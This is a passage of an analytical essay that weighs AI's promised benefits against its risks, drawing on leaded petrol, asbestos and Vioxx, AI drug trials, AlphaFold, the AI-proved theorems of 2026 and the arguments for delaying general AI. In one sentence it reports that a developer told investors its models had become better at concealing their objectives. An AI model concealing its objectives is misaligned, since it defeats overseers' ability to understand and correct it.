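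Clair Patterson, a geochemist, upset this consensus while measuring lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth, when he found modern lead contaminating everything in his laboratory. In 1965 he reported that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. He lost research funding and nearly lost his job. Even in 1972, when the US Environmental Protection Agency first proposed to limit lead in petrol on health grounds, the official who drafted the rule had trouble finding scientists who would support it in public, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*. American drivers could buy leaded petrol from 1923 until about 1986.

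The delay mattered because the harm was widespread. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a scientific review, attributes damage to children's intelligence and millions of early deaths worldwide to leaded petrol. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted in an April 1925 speech that "conditions will grow worse so gradually" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed, according to *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*.

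Asbestos shows that an early, independent check may not be enough. British factory inspectors noticed its effects on workers in 1898. A government survey in 1930 found that a quarter of the industry's workers had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, and Britain regulated the factories the next year. Yet no country banned asbestos completely until Denmark did in 1980. Asbestos diseases can take decades to appear, so each generation of managers could blame the deaths on bad working conditions in the past. The American Public Health Association's *Eliminating Exposure to Asbestos* (2020) puts asbestos deaths at about 255,000 a year worldwide.

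Vioxx was on the market for only five years. Merck paid for both of the trials that mattered. Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), in *Expression of Concern*, told readers of the medical journal they edited that the report of the first trial contained inaccurate data and left out three heart attacks among patients on Vioxx. The second trial compared Vioxx with a placebo to test whether it prevented growths in the bowel. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005), in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*, reported about twice as many clotting events on Vioxx as on the placebo. Merck had withdrawn the drug in September 2004, as soon as it learned the result.

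Research that a company pays for can therefore reveal that its own product is harmful. The trial did so partly because it had a proper comparison group and the researchers were counting heart attacks. Nobody ran a trial like that for leaded petrol, and once nearly every car used it, hardly anyone was left to serve as a comparison group. AI could be just as hard to study if everybody is using it before anyone has measured its effects.

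### Denied harm and admitted harm

The makers of leaded petrol denied that the public was in danger. In October 1924, after five refinery workers had died, Midgley met reporters, poured the additive over his hands and held a bottle of it under his nose for a minute. He blamed the injuries on workers who hadn't followed instructions. Kovarik quotes a confidential report in which DuPont, the chemical company that made the additive, said that it and its partners already knew the additive was extremely hazardous.

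The asbestos industry was more candid among its own members. Swetonic (1973), who ran the industry's information association in North America, told an audience of manufacturers that asbestos could undoubtedly cause cancer and that insulation workers were dying "at an appalling rate". He complained that the press took no interest in the lives asbestos protected. But he presented as good news a survey showing that only 22% of Americans knew about the danger, and he said the manufacturers would win the publicity battle when the press stopped printing anything about asbestos.

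The lead companies hid the harm their product did, whereas AI developers have disclosed the dangers of theirs publicly, even to prospective shareholders. But AI developers have much less evidence of benefit. Drivers in 1925 could hear that leaded gasoline had stopped their engines knocking, and researchers could count the bleeds that Vioxx prevented. AI is already useful, but the benefits big enough to weigh against human extinction, such as an end to most disease, are still forecasts.

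This candour can be read as honesty, and it deserves some credit. Concealment did much of the damage in the older cases. If the lead companies had published the warnings that scientists sent them before 1924, the refinery workers might have refused the job, and Kehoe would have found it harder to keep reassuring people for 40 years. A developer that admits a danger gives governments time to prepare and critics their best evidence. It also risks its reputation, which Midgley was unwilling to do.

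The less generous reading is that the admission makes the conduct worse. A chemist who sells a poison because he thinks it is harmless has made a mistake, but he would need an extraordinarily good reason to sell it if he believed there was a one-in-ten chance that it would kill everyone. If Howard had told the 1925 conference that his additive had a 10% chance of ending the human race, his openness would not have persuaded anyone to let him continue. His company admitted only a possible hazard, and it stopped selling the fuel for months while the experts worked. The AI developers admit a far greater danger and have kept selling their models.

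Amodei could answer that no foreign government was about to release a more dangerous version of leaded petrol, but he would be repeating his argument about rivals rather than making one about benefits.

Both readings can be right. Candour is a good reason to think better of the people involved, and it makes the harm easier to study. But the maker's honesty is not one of the five premises of a net-benefit defence. Admitting the risk helps in estimating p × H, but it doesn't increase B, show that the cures would not have come from something safer, or fund independent research to find out.

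A general warning such as "AI could be catastrophic" is also easier to give than a specific one, because it describes the whole industry and commits no company to doing anything. When Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at concealing their objectives, it gave outsiders a claim they could test. The equivalent in 1924 would have been a list of the poisoned workers, their symptoms and what each had handled. Burnham asked for almost exactly that at the conference, because no government agency had one.

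### Four bad endings are not a sample

These cases show how a net-benefit defence can go wrong, but not how often. People remember leaded petrol, asbestos and Vioxx because they ended badly, and "too cheap to meter" because it was so wrong. If companies had defended 100 hazardous products by their benefits and 96 of the defences had turned out to be right, someone who wrote about only the four failures would tell the same story as if all 100 had failed.

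The problem gets worse once a product has removed a danger, because people forget the danger and notice only the harm the product does. According to the publisher's summary of Maines's *Asbestos and Fire*, asbestos and other protections worked so well that Americans forgot how deadly fires used to be. But some harms stay hidden for a long time, which biases people in the product's favour. In 1960, an economist listing hazardous products that had been worth the risk could easily have included leaded petrol.

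A fair test of the argument from benefit would start with a list of products that somebody drew up before the results were known. A New York Times editorial from November 1924, which Kovarik quotes, provides a very short one. It defended leaded petrol by arguing that nobody wanted to stop making explosives or aeroplanes just because they were dangerous. The same argument was wrong about leaded petrol but proved right about aeroplanes. Flying was very dangerous in 1924, and today an airline passenger is much safer than someone driving the same distance. Aeroplanes could also cross an ocean in hours, which trains and ships could not.

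Aeroplane failures were easier to learn from than the harms of leaded petrol. A crash is obvious and immediate, and it kills a limited number of people. Independent investigators can examine the wreckage, and engineers can fix the fault before the next flight. Lessons from thousands of crashes over a century made flying safe. Developers may be able to learn in the same way from some of AI's dangers, such as a faulty medical chatbot or a clumsy cyberattack. They could not learn from an extinction, so a defender who compares AI to the aeroplane has to explain how AI would become safe without this kind of trial and error.

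## What has AI delivered so far, and how much of it is AI's doing?

AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades, predicted the shapes of nearly all known proteins and written a great deal of software. By early December 2026 it had not produced an approved medicine. Its record is strongest in mathematics, which matters least to the argument that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, because few people would accept a risk of extinction in exchange for advances in mathematics.

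### Drugs in trials

No drug that AI discovered or designed had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. It is hard to say how many are in trials because there is no agreed definition of an AI drug. A company may use the label if software helped to find the protein that the drug should act on (its target), design the molecule, or predict how it will behave in the body. Jayatunga, Ayers, Bruens and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, counted 67 in trials in 2023.

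Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is the closest to approval. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it, and the drug company Takeda bought it for $4 billion. Its two main trials had 693 and 1,108 patients, according to Chovatiya (2026), in *Q&A*. After 16 weeks, about 70% of those taking it had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 11% to 13% of those on a placebo. Campbell (2026), in *EADV 2026*, reports a further trial in which zasocitinib cleared the skin completely in 36.5% of patients, compared with 13.9% for an older pill, deucravacitinib. The FDA should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

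That would be a substantial benefit, but AI deserves only part of the credit. Nimbus combined physics-based simulation with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, but it already knew which protein to target. Deucravacitinib, approved in 2022, blocks the same protein, TYK2, according to BioPharma Dive. The software helped chemists make a better drug of a known kind. Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry*, an interview about the design, reports that zasocitinib blocks about 91% of TYK2 activity, compared with 24% for deucravacitinib at its usual dose. Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, told an interviewer that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use".

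Generate Biomedicines, another American company, is testing an antibody for severe asthma in two final-stage trials of 786 people each. It says it "optimized" the antibody with AI. The results should arrive in late 2028 or early 2029. Other candidates have failed. Verge Genomics used AI to find a treatment for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, but the drug got no further than an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*).

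Isomorphic Labs missed the date it had set for starting human trials and was still preparing for them in November. Its own drugs are for cancer and immune diseases, and some of its new $5 billion will pay for the capacity to test them in people.

### Does AI pick better drugs?

A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials. Phase 1 tests safety and dose in a few dozen people, phase 2 tests for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 tests it on hundreds or thousands. Jayatunga and colleagues used results up to the end of 2023 to calculate how often AI-discovered drugs had passed the first two phases.

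| Phase | AI-discovered drugs that passed | Their success rate | Usual rate, by the FDA's rough figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 of 24 | 88% | 70% |
| 2 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 33% |

If AI drugs had the usual 70% chance of passing phase 1, at least 21 of 24 would pass only about 4% of the time. So the better result in phase 1 is probably not luck, though companies may have started with easier targets. In phase 2, ten ordinary drugs would do at least as well as the AI drugs about 43% of the time. Too few AI drugs have finished phase 3 to give a useful rate.

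The advantage might shrink because a drug's benefit depends on the disease, while software has become good at predicting chemistry, which largely determines whether a drug is safe and reaches the right part of the body. Even a perfectly designed molecule will fail if it blocks a protein that doesn't matter in the disease. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that Insilico Medicine, which has an incentive to say otherwise, accepts that AI-discovered drugs have failed in phase 2 about as often as other drugs.

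Even if the phase 1 pass rate rose permanently from 70% to 88%, only about a quarter more drugs would reach patients for the same number of attempts, assuming pass rates in later phases stayed the same. That would be welcome, but developers are promising a tenfold speedup.

### The rentosertib trial

Insilico's own drug, rentosertib, is a better test of AI than zasocitinib because the company used software to choose the target as well as the molecule. The drug is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis, and existing drugs can slow the scarring but not reverse it.

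*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a 12-week trial of the drug in 71 patients in China. The researchers randomly assigned 18 patients to each of three doses and 17 to a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking what. The trial mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured how much air each patient could breathe out after a full breath, which falls as the disease advances.

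After three months, patients on the highest single dose, 60 mg once a day, could breathe out an average of 98.4 ml more than at the start, while those on the placebo lost 20.3 ml. The difference of about 119 ml is encouraging for a disease that normally only gets worse.

It is also very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the average change, ran from a gain of 10.9 to 185.9 ml on the drug, and from a loss of 116.1 ml to a gain of 75.6 ml on the placebo. Combining the two gives a plausible range for the difference of roughly 11 ml in the placebo's favour to 248 ml in the drug's, so the drug may have done nothing. The 60 mg group was also one of three, and the best of three small groups will often look good by chance.

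Seven of the 18 patients on that dose had a serious medical problem during the trial, compared with three of the 17 on the placebo, by AJMC's count. Xu and colleagues report that the serious problems they attributed to the treatment were rare and about equally common in every group. With so few patients, both this difference and the 119 ml result could be due to chance.

Simon Cruwys, a pharmacologist who had no part in the trial, told Saintsing in *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment* that rentosertib gave no extra benefit to patients already taking one of the two established drugs. He wanted an explanation before anyone ran a larger trial, because a new drug that adds nothing to older and soon cheaper ones would struggle to sell.

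Insilico went ahead with the phase 3 trial, and the first patient received a dose in September 2026. About 320 people at 47 Chinese centres will take rentosertib or a placebo for a year. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*, a scientific review from October, still treats the drug's effect as unconfirmed.

Insilico hopes for results in December 2029 and approval in September 2030, according to *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026). It identified the drug's target at the end of 2019, so getting from target to approval would take almost 11 years. Its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said that AI can get from nothing to a candidate drug in 9 to 18 months, but that "after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic".

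Finding a drug candidate usually takes two and a half to four years, according to *AI Meets IPF*, an article by Insilico. Rentosertib took about 18 months, so AI saved one to two and a half years. Without AI, the drug would have taken roughly 12 to 13 years in total, so AI cut that time by 9% to 19%.

### Splitting the credit for one drug

If the trial succeeds and rentosertib saves lives, how much of that would be AI's doing? *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes the early work in enough detail to attempt an answer.

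The researchers began with a program called PandaOmics, which ranked proteins by how promising they looked as targets. It analysed genetic and protein data from patients' tissue, along with scientific papers, grant applications and trial records. The researchers limited the search to kinases, proteins that switch other proteins on and off, and set the program to favour ones that were new as targets and that a small molecule could reach. A kinase called TNIK ranked first.

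Ren and colleagues cite earlier research that tied TNIK to five of the chemical pathways that drive scarring, though nobody had studied it as a target for this disease. An investigator on the phase 3 trial therefore overstated the software's achievement by saying that nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before. The program identified a useful connection that human researchers had missed, although earlier papers already contained part of the evidence for it.

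A second program, Chemistry42, designed the molecule. Thirty models proposed structures in parallel and Insilico's scientists gave them feedback, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Drug Discovery*, the company's account of the work. But the programs needed the shape of TNIK, which other scientists had already worked out and published, along with the structures of two earlier molecules that block it. The researchers aimed at the part of the protein that most kinase drugs target.

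The first molecules stuck to TNIK well but dissolved poorly, and liver enzymes broke them down too fast. Chemists made and tested improved versions until one worked in mice and rats. Eight healthy volunteers in Australia then took tiny doses of it, another 78 took part in a trial in New Zealand, and the 71 patients in China followed.

| Step | AI's part | What people and earlier research supplied |
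|---|---|---|
| Finding the target | Ranked TNIK first | Patients' tissue, earlier studies of TNIK, the decision to search among kinases |
| Designing the molecule | Proposed structures | The published shape of TNIK, a standard place to attack it, scientists' feedback |
| Chemistry and animal tests | Suggested improvements | Making the compounds and testing them in cells and animals |
| Human trials | Very little | Volunteers, doctors, regulators and several years |

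Estimating AI's share takes some guesswork. Suppose AI did half of the work of finding the target, 60% of the design, 20% of the chemistry and none of the trials. If all four steps count equally, AI's share is (50 + 60 + 20 + 0) / 4, or about a third. If each step is weighted by how long it took, the first three count for only 14%, because they took 18 months out of almost 11 years, and AI's share falls to about 6%.

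Neither weighting is correct, since a short step can matter more than a long one. A company can truthfully say that a drug would not exist without its AI and still be responsible for only a small part of the benefit. Insilico could claim all the credit for AI because nobody would have tried TNIK without it, but there would also be no drug without the volunteers, or perhaps without the scientists who published the protein's shape. If everyone whose contribution was necessary got 100% of the credit, the shares would add up to several hundred per cent.

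Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini played no part in discovering the two drugs that people most often cite as proof of what AI can do for medicine. Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020, and Insilico settled on rentosertib in early 2021, almost two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. General models may be helping chemists to design better drugs now, but those drugs are too new to have gone through trials. The developers of general models can point to rentosertib as a sign of what software can do, but not as a benefit of their own models.

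### AlphaFold and fifty years of protein data

Google DeepMind has a much stronger claim to AlphaFold. A protein is a chain of small units that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape by experiment can take months or years. In 2020, teams in a regular contest called CASP predicted shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published. For about two thirds of the proteins, AlphaFold 2's predictions were roughly as accurate as an experiment. DeepMind later released free predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and in 2024 DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

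In *AI in Science*, the Innovation Growth Lab (2025), a group that studies research policy, tried to measure AlphaFold 2's effect on science by comparing researchers who used it with similar ones who didn't. The users submitted over 40% more new experimental protein structures to the public archive. This is a little surprising, since predicted structures might have made experiments less necessary, but a good prediction apparently helps researchers interpret their measurements. Clinical papers were also about twice as likely to cite research linked to AlphaFold as other work on protein structure.

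DeepMind paid for the study, which is a reason to want a second study with independent funding. A bigger problem is that laboratories weren't assigned AlphaFold at random. Ambitious laboratories tend to adopt new tools first, and they might have done better anyway. The study also measured structures and citations, which may lead to treatments but aren't treatments.

AlphaFold depended heavily on other people's data. It learned from about 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, an archive that scientists founded in 1971 and filled mostly at public expense. The archive's American branch estimates that working out an average structure again would cost about $100,000. At that price, replacing the training data would cost about $17 billion.

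Every team in the 2020 contest could use the same archive, and DeepMind did far better than the rest, so it clearly deserves the credit for its lead. But no team could have done well without the archive, and DeepMind could not have bought it at any price it was likely to pay.

Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company, also relies on other people's data. In written evidence to the British Parliament, it called access to data "critical infrastructure" for finding drugs with AI. The sources it listed include UK Biobank, a public project that holds health records and genetic data from half a million volunteers.

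### The theorems of 2026

In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points, for example, can form two equilateral triangles with a shared side, which gives five such pairs. Erdős knew of grid-like patterns in which the number of pairs grows slightly faster than the number of points, and he conjectured that no pattern could do much better. Nine outside mathematicians verified the model's proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026).

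By July, somebody using Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which proposed a simple test for whether certain sets of equations can be run in reverse. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) notes that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The hypothesis describes how prime numbers are spread out and was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

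OpenAI's most disputed physics result concerns Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had relied on the theory for decades before anyone had shown that its quantum version makes mathematical sense in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that it does, for the version of the theory without matter. This is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million. The other half, proving that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero, was still open in late November, as Dan Kagan-Kans (November 2026) reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*.

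Five outside experts examined OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang-Mills theory exists and accepted it. But Douglas, Gross and colleagues also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof relies on (*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, November 2026).

Three computer scientists separated AI's contribution from their own much more clearly that month. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the shortest set of links that connects all the points in a network. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", and that they had verified, simplified and explained them. Scott Aaronson (November 2026) quotes the statement in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The three researchers gave a general model nearly all the credit for the new ideas, which no one could reasonably do for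 rentosertib.

The dispute over Yang–Mills is partly about giving proper credit, but it also affects forecasts of AI progress. If the proof needed decades of human groundwork, AI may advance more slowly on problems that lack it. OpenAI could fairly reply that other people had the same groundwork and hadn't finished the proof. As with AlphaFold, the AI company completed the last step, building on the work of people who won't share in the prize.

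It is unclear how much practical good these theorems will do. In October OpenAI published a way to multiply whole numbers in very slightly fewer steps than most experts had thought possible, but it will not make anyone's computer noticeably faster. Mathematics sometimes becomes useful much later, as the study of prime numbers did when it became the basis of much modern encryption. It is reasonable to count these results as evidence that AI can speed up science, but not yet as evidence that people live longer or better because of it.

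### Why proofs came before cures

A computer can check a formal proof, one written out in full logical detail, without human help. Developers use these checks to train their models. The model tries a problem, a program checks the answer, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The trained model can then try thousands of approaches to a new problem and keep the one that passes.

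Suppose only one attempt in 10,000 is right. If each check takes a second, a computer can get through them all in under three hours. If each check is a 12-week trial, running them one after another would take about 2,300 years. Running them all at once, with 71 patients in each, would require 710,000 patients, or about one in seven people worldwide with this lung disease if Insilico's estimate of five million is right.

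Researchers therefore use faster tests first, such as whether a molecule sticks to its target or helps a mouse. These tests make mistakes, which matter more as the number of candidates grows. Suppose AI proposes a million molecules, of which 100 would help patients. If a laboratory test passes all 100 and wrongly passes 1% of the rest, about 10,100 molecules remain, and 99% of them are useless. The value of having more candidates in medicine therefore depends on how accurately tests can sort them. Mathematicians can make a million attempts without this problem because a proof checker almost never passes a bad proof.

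In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. If they are right, the theorems of 2026 are weak evidence about cures, because hospitals cannot accept a drug within weeks, as mathematicians could with a proof.

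An optimist could answer that some of AI's predictions in medicine can be checked. AlphaFold succeeded because laboratories had already measured the structures of many proteins, and the good phase 1 results suggest that software can predict safety fairly well. AI could also help to invent better tests, as Dario Amodei expects. This seems right, and the advantage is again greatest for diseases in which results show quickly. Doctors can see within 16 weeks whether a psoriasis drug has cleared a patient's skin, but they will need a year to find out whether rentosertib slows scarring in the lungs.

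### Output and productivity

AI has so far raised American output mainly because companies are spending so much to build it. The economist Jason Furman estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%. The effect is small for such an investment boom because most of the money goes on imports. Including the extra spending by people whose shares have risen brings the total to about 0.6%.

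Neither figure measures how much AI benefits people. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever uses it. The promise of abundance depends on productivity, which is how much people produce per hour of work. Furman calls the signs of a productivity gain "debatable and not large".

Programming should be the easiest place to find a gain from AI, because AI has become very good at it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 programmers at a company that had told them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per programmer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. It is hard to say how much of this was due to AI, because programmers whose boss counts code changes can also split their work into smaller pieces.

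Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30% and downloads didn't rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). People still have to decide what to build, review the code and persuade others to use it. Drug developers face much the same problem when AI speeds up discovery but trials take as long as before.

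These figures could understate the benefit. A shopkeeper who has a chatbot write a program for her own stockroom will never release it, so nobody will download it. GDP also misses most of the value of free advice. New technologies often take a long time to show up in the statistics. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that computers were everywhere except in the productivity figures, and American productivity growth picked up only in the mid-1990s. Companies had to reorganise their work around computers first, and they may have to do the same with AI.

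## What should the promised benefits be compared with?

In the net-benefit defence, B is the difference between a world with the product and a world without it. A developer who promises a cure has described only the world with the product. The world without it might still have ordinary science, specialised AI tools, the same AI a few years later or from a rival, or a different use of the money. The product might deliver a cure decades earlier than ordinary science would, but only months earlier than a rival's version would.

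The right comparison depends on who is choosing. A government deciding whether to allow general AI at all should compare the promised benefits with what ordinary science and narrow AI tools would achieve. A regulator setting the pace should compare fast development with slow development. A company deciding whether to continue should compare continuing with what would happen if it alone stopped.

### Ordinary progress

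Amodei builds this comparison into his forecast, since he promises the progress that human biologists would otherwise make in the next 50 to 100 years. By his account, AI would speed up the arrival of cures that human scientists would eventually find anyway. The last of these cures would arrive 45 to 90 years early. Those that scientists would have found sooner would arrive early by a smaller margin, so the average gain is about half as long.

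If AI finds a cure in 2036 that people would otherwise have found in 2076, it saves a man who falls ill in 2050, but his granddaughter, who falls ill in 2090, would have had the cure anyway. Earlier arrival is therefore worth a great deal to people alive now and little to people born much later. AI could still help the granddaughter if it kept science permanently ahead, so that she had medicines people without AI would not have found until 2150. But nobody has described those medicines, and in an extinction her generation would die or never be born.

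Cancer is the easiest case to work out because Amodei relies on a trend, a fall in death rates of about 2% a year. *Cancer statistics, 2026* (Siegel, Kratzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a slower fall in the United States, of 1.0% a year in the 1990s and 1.5% a year since 2001. *The global, regional, and national burden of cancer, 1990–2023* reports that the age-adjusted death rate fell by 23.9% worldwide between 1990 and 2023, or about 0.8% a year, but rose by 16.6% in lower-middle-income countries.

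| Yearly fall in the death rate | After 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years | Years until a 95% fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (Amodei's figure) | 18% | 64% | 87% | 148 |
| 1.5% (United States since 2001) | 14% | 53% | 78% | 198 |
| 0.8% (the world since 1990) | 8% | 33% | 55% | 373 |

The slower trends weaken Amodei's claim that people are on track to eliminate most cancer this century. They also make AI's possible contribution larger, because there would be less progress without it.

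Siegel and colleagues expect about 626,000 Americans to die of cancer in 2026. If AI cut the death rate by 95% within ten years, and the population kept its present size and age, about 31,000 people a year would then die of cancer. Compared with today's rate, AI would prevent 595,000 deaths a year. Compared with a rate that kept falling by 1.5% a year through human science alone, AI would prevent 507,000 deaths in the tenth year, 263,000 in the fiftieth and 107,000 in the hundredth.

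It is easy to mistakenly use today's death rates as the baseline for an AI company's benefits. Siegel and colleagues report that the United States has averted 4.8 million cancer deaths since 1991, compared with the number expected if death rates had stayed at their peak. They credit mainly less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment. Their method is a fair way to measure the combined effect of everything that changed, but an AI company that measured its success against today's rates in the same way would also be claiming credit for gains from these other causes.

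### Specialised tools

Scientists working without general AI would still have narrow AI, so the fairer comparison is with ordinary science plus the best specialised tools.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues for stopping at AI tools. In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, he says people can get almost everything they want from AI without building systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous at once. A system with one of these properties is fairly safe, and one with two needs more care. AlphaGo, for example, is highly capable and plays the board game Go better than any human, but it can do nothing else. Aguirre would give such tools to biologists and doctors. He sees no need for a datacentre full of digital geniuses when there are already "millions of humans whose genius AI can help bring out".

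Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, reach a similar conclusion for different reasons in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They question whether even humans are truly general, and call artificial general intelligence a flawed concept for describing AI's future. If they are right, specialised systems may be better products as well as safer ones.

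The promised goods differ in how much generality they need. Here is a rough sorting:

| Promised good | Could specialised tools deliver it? |
|---|---|
| Predicted protein shapes | Yes, AlphaFold already has |
| A better drug for a known target | Largely, as with zasocitinib |
| The best existing treatment for each cancer patient | Probably, with doctors making the decisions |
| A century of medicine in ten years | Probably not, because there are too few scientists to use the tools |
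| A personal AI for everyone | No, because it has to help with anything, though it need not act on its own |
| Much faster economic growth | Unlikely, if people remain the bottleneck |

Amodei's reply is his virtual biologist, which would take over the whole research process, because speeding up only one step leaves the others as slow as before. According to the University of Cambridge, Demis Hassabis told an audience in Cambridge that he had always believed general AI could be "the ultimate general purpose tool" for understanding the universe.

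How much an autonomous system would add depends on what scientists are waiting for. Suppose a project needs 100 experiments in a row, each taking a week, and a scientist with good tools needs a day after each one to decide what to do next. The project takes 800 days. An AI that decides instantly would finish it in 700, which is 12.5% less time. Its bigger advantage is that a developer can run a million copies of it much sooner than anyone could train a million biologists. Autonomous AI would therefore help most by starting projects that nobody has time for, provided there are enough laboratories to carry them out.

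In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025) estimated the difference for the whole economy using 1,000 simulations of the years to 2045. Output grew by an average of 1.8% a year without further AI, 2.0% with AI that only assists people, and 5.8% with agents that can replace workers and copy themselves. By 2045, the economy with agents was on average about 3.6 times as large as the one with assistive AI.

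That last figure overstates the typical gain, because a few simulations with explosive growth pull up the average. An economy growing at 5.8% for 20 years ends up only 2.1 times as large as one growing at 2.0%. The median growth rate with agents was 4.6%, which would make it about 1.7 times as large. Sytsma also assumes that the number of people limits growth in the world with tools, and that agents are safe and can substitute perfectly for humans. He says his results are one side of a cost-benefit calculation. They do support the developers on one point. In his simulations, economies where agents made up less than a quarter of the research workforce gained very little from them, so limiting the use of agents might forfeit most of the growth.

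GDP is a poor guide to cures, though, and the argument for tools is stronger in medicine. Amodei himself wants drug regulators to prepare for AI that predicts toxicity, works out doses and models how the body absorbs a drug, all of which are specialised tasks. If trials take up most of the time between an idea and a medicine, good tools for trials and faster regulators might save patients more years than a brilliant autonomous AI chemist.

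Aguirre admits that curing every disease would take longer with tools alone, and calls this "a real cost". Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, suspects that the loss would be greater than Aguirre hopes. Carlsmith is probably right if the goal is a century of medical progress in ten years, though Aguirre is probably right that tools would be enough for many individual drugs. Only the benefits that general AI would add to those of tools could justify its danger, and none of the developers has estimated these for medicine. Aguirre warns that tools could also let someone with bad intentions do the work of a team of chemists, but a tool that predicts toxicity would not take over the internet.

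### The same AI, a few years later

Delaying general AI gives up much less of its benefit than never building it. If AI would bring a cure 40 years early, a two-year delay would still leave it 38 years early, preserving 95% of the time gained. But people would die during the delay, roughly a million of them in the American cancer example. Anyone who believes the promise and supports a delay has to accept those deaths.

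Carlsmith uses a similar figure for the whole world. About 60 million of the 8 billion people alive die each year, or 0.75%. Even if safe superintelligence abolished death, getting it a year sooner would save at most about 0.75% of people. He thinks a year of extra safety research could easily reduce the risk of catastrophe by more than that, at least for the first few years, especially if future generations count as well. He reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who counted only the interests of people alive today, also found that a delay could be justified, but generally one of a few years at most. On either view, what matters most is how quickly the risk falls during the delay. There is good reason to wait a year if that would cut the risk from 5% to 1%, but none if the risk is 30% and research cannot reduce it.

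Aguirre argues that waiting until AI is safe has an advantage over rushing, because "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards". This holds for short delays. At today's death rate, about 1.5% of people would die during a two-year wait and about 7% during a ten-year one. It would not hold for a 50-year wait, which most people alive now would not survive.

Delay also means lost output. In Sytsma's median simulation, getting self-copying agents one year earlier was worth about 60% of a year's GDP, or roughly 5% of a year's GDP for each month. This estimate assumes that the agents are safe, so it measures the loss from a delay that turns out to have been unnecessary.

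A pause is not always safer than continuing development. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) distinguishes two effects of pausing for an extra month. The research done in that month makes all later development safer, but a laboratory that already has dangerous models remains exposed to them in the meantime. The extra month is worthwhile only if the research reduces risk by more than the longer exposure adds. The calculation gets harder if the supply of chips keeps growing, because the laboratory will have more computing power when it resumes and may then move faster than it would have before.

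Developers could also combine the delay with specialised AI tools. If those tools delivered a third of the promised health benefits during the delay, people would lose a third less by waiting. Carlsmith adds that weaker AI systems could protect people from other dangers in the meantime.

Anthropic has moved towards accepting a delay. In January 2026 Amodei called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", although he saw a path to "slight moderation". In June the company suggested that a slowdown might benefit the world if Anthropic's competitors worldwide agreed to it and someone could enforce it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). By September Amodei was calling for a slowdown.

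### The same AI from another company

In the same January essay, Amodei wrote that if one company does not build powerful AI, "others will do so nearly as fast". If so, one company's withdrawal would have little effect on either the benefits or the risk.

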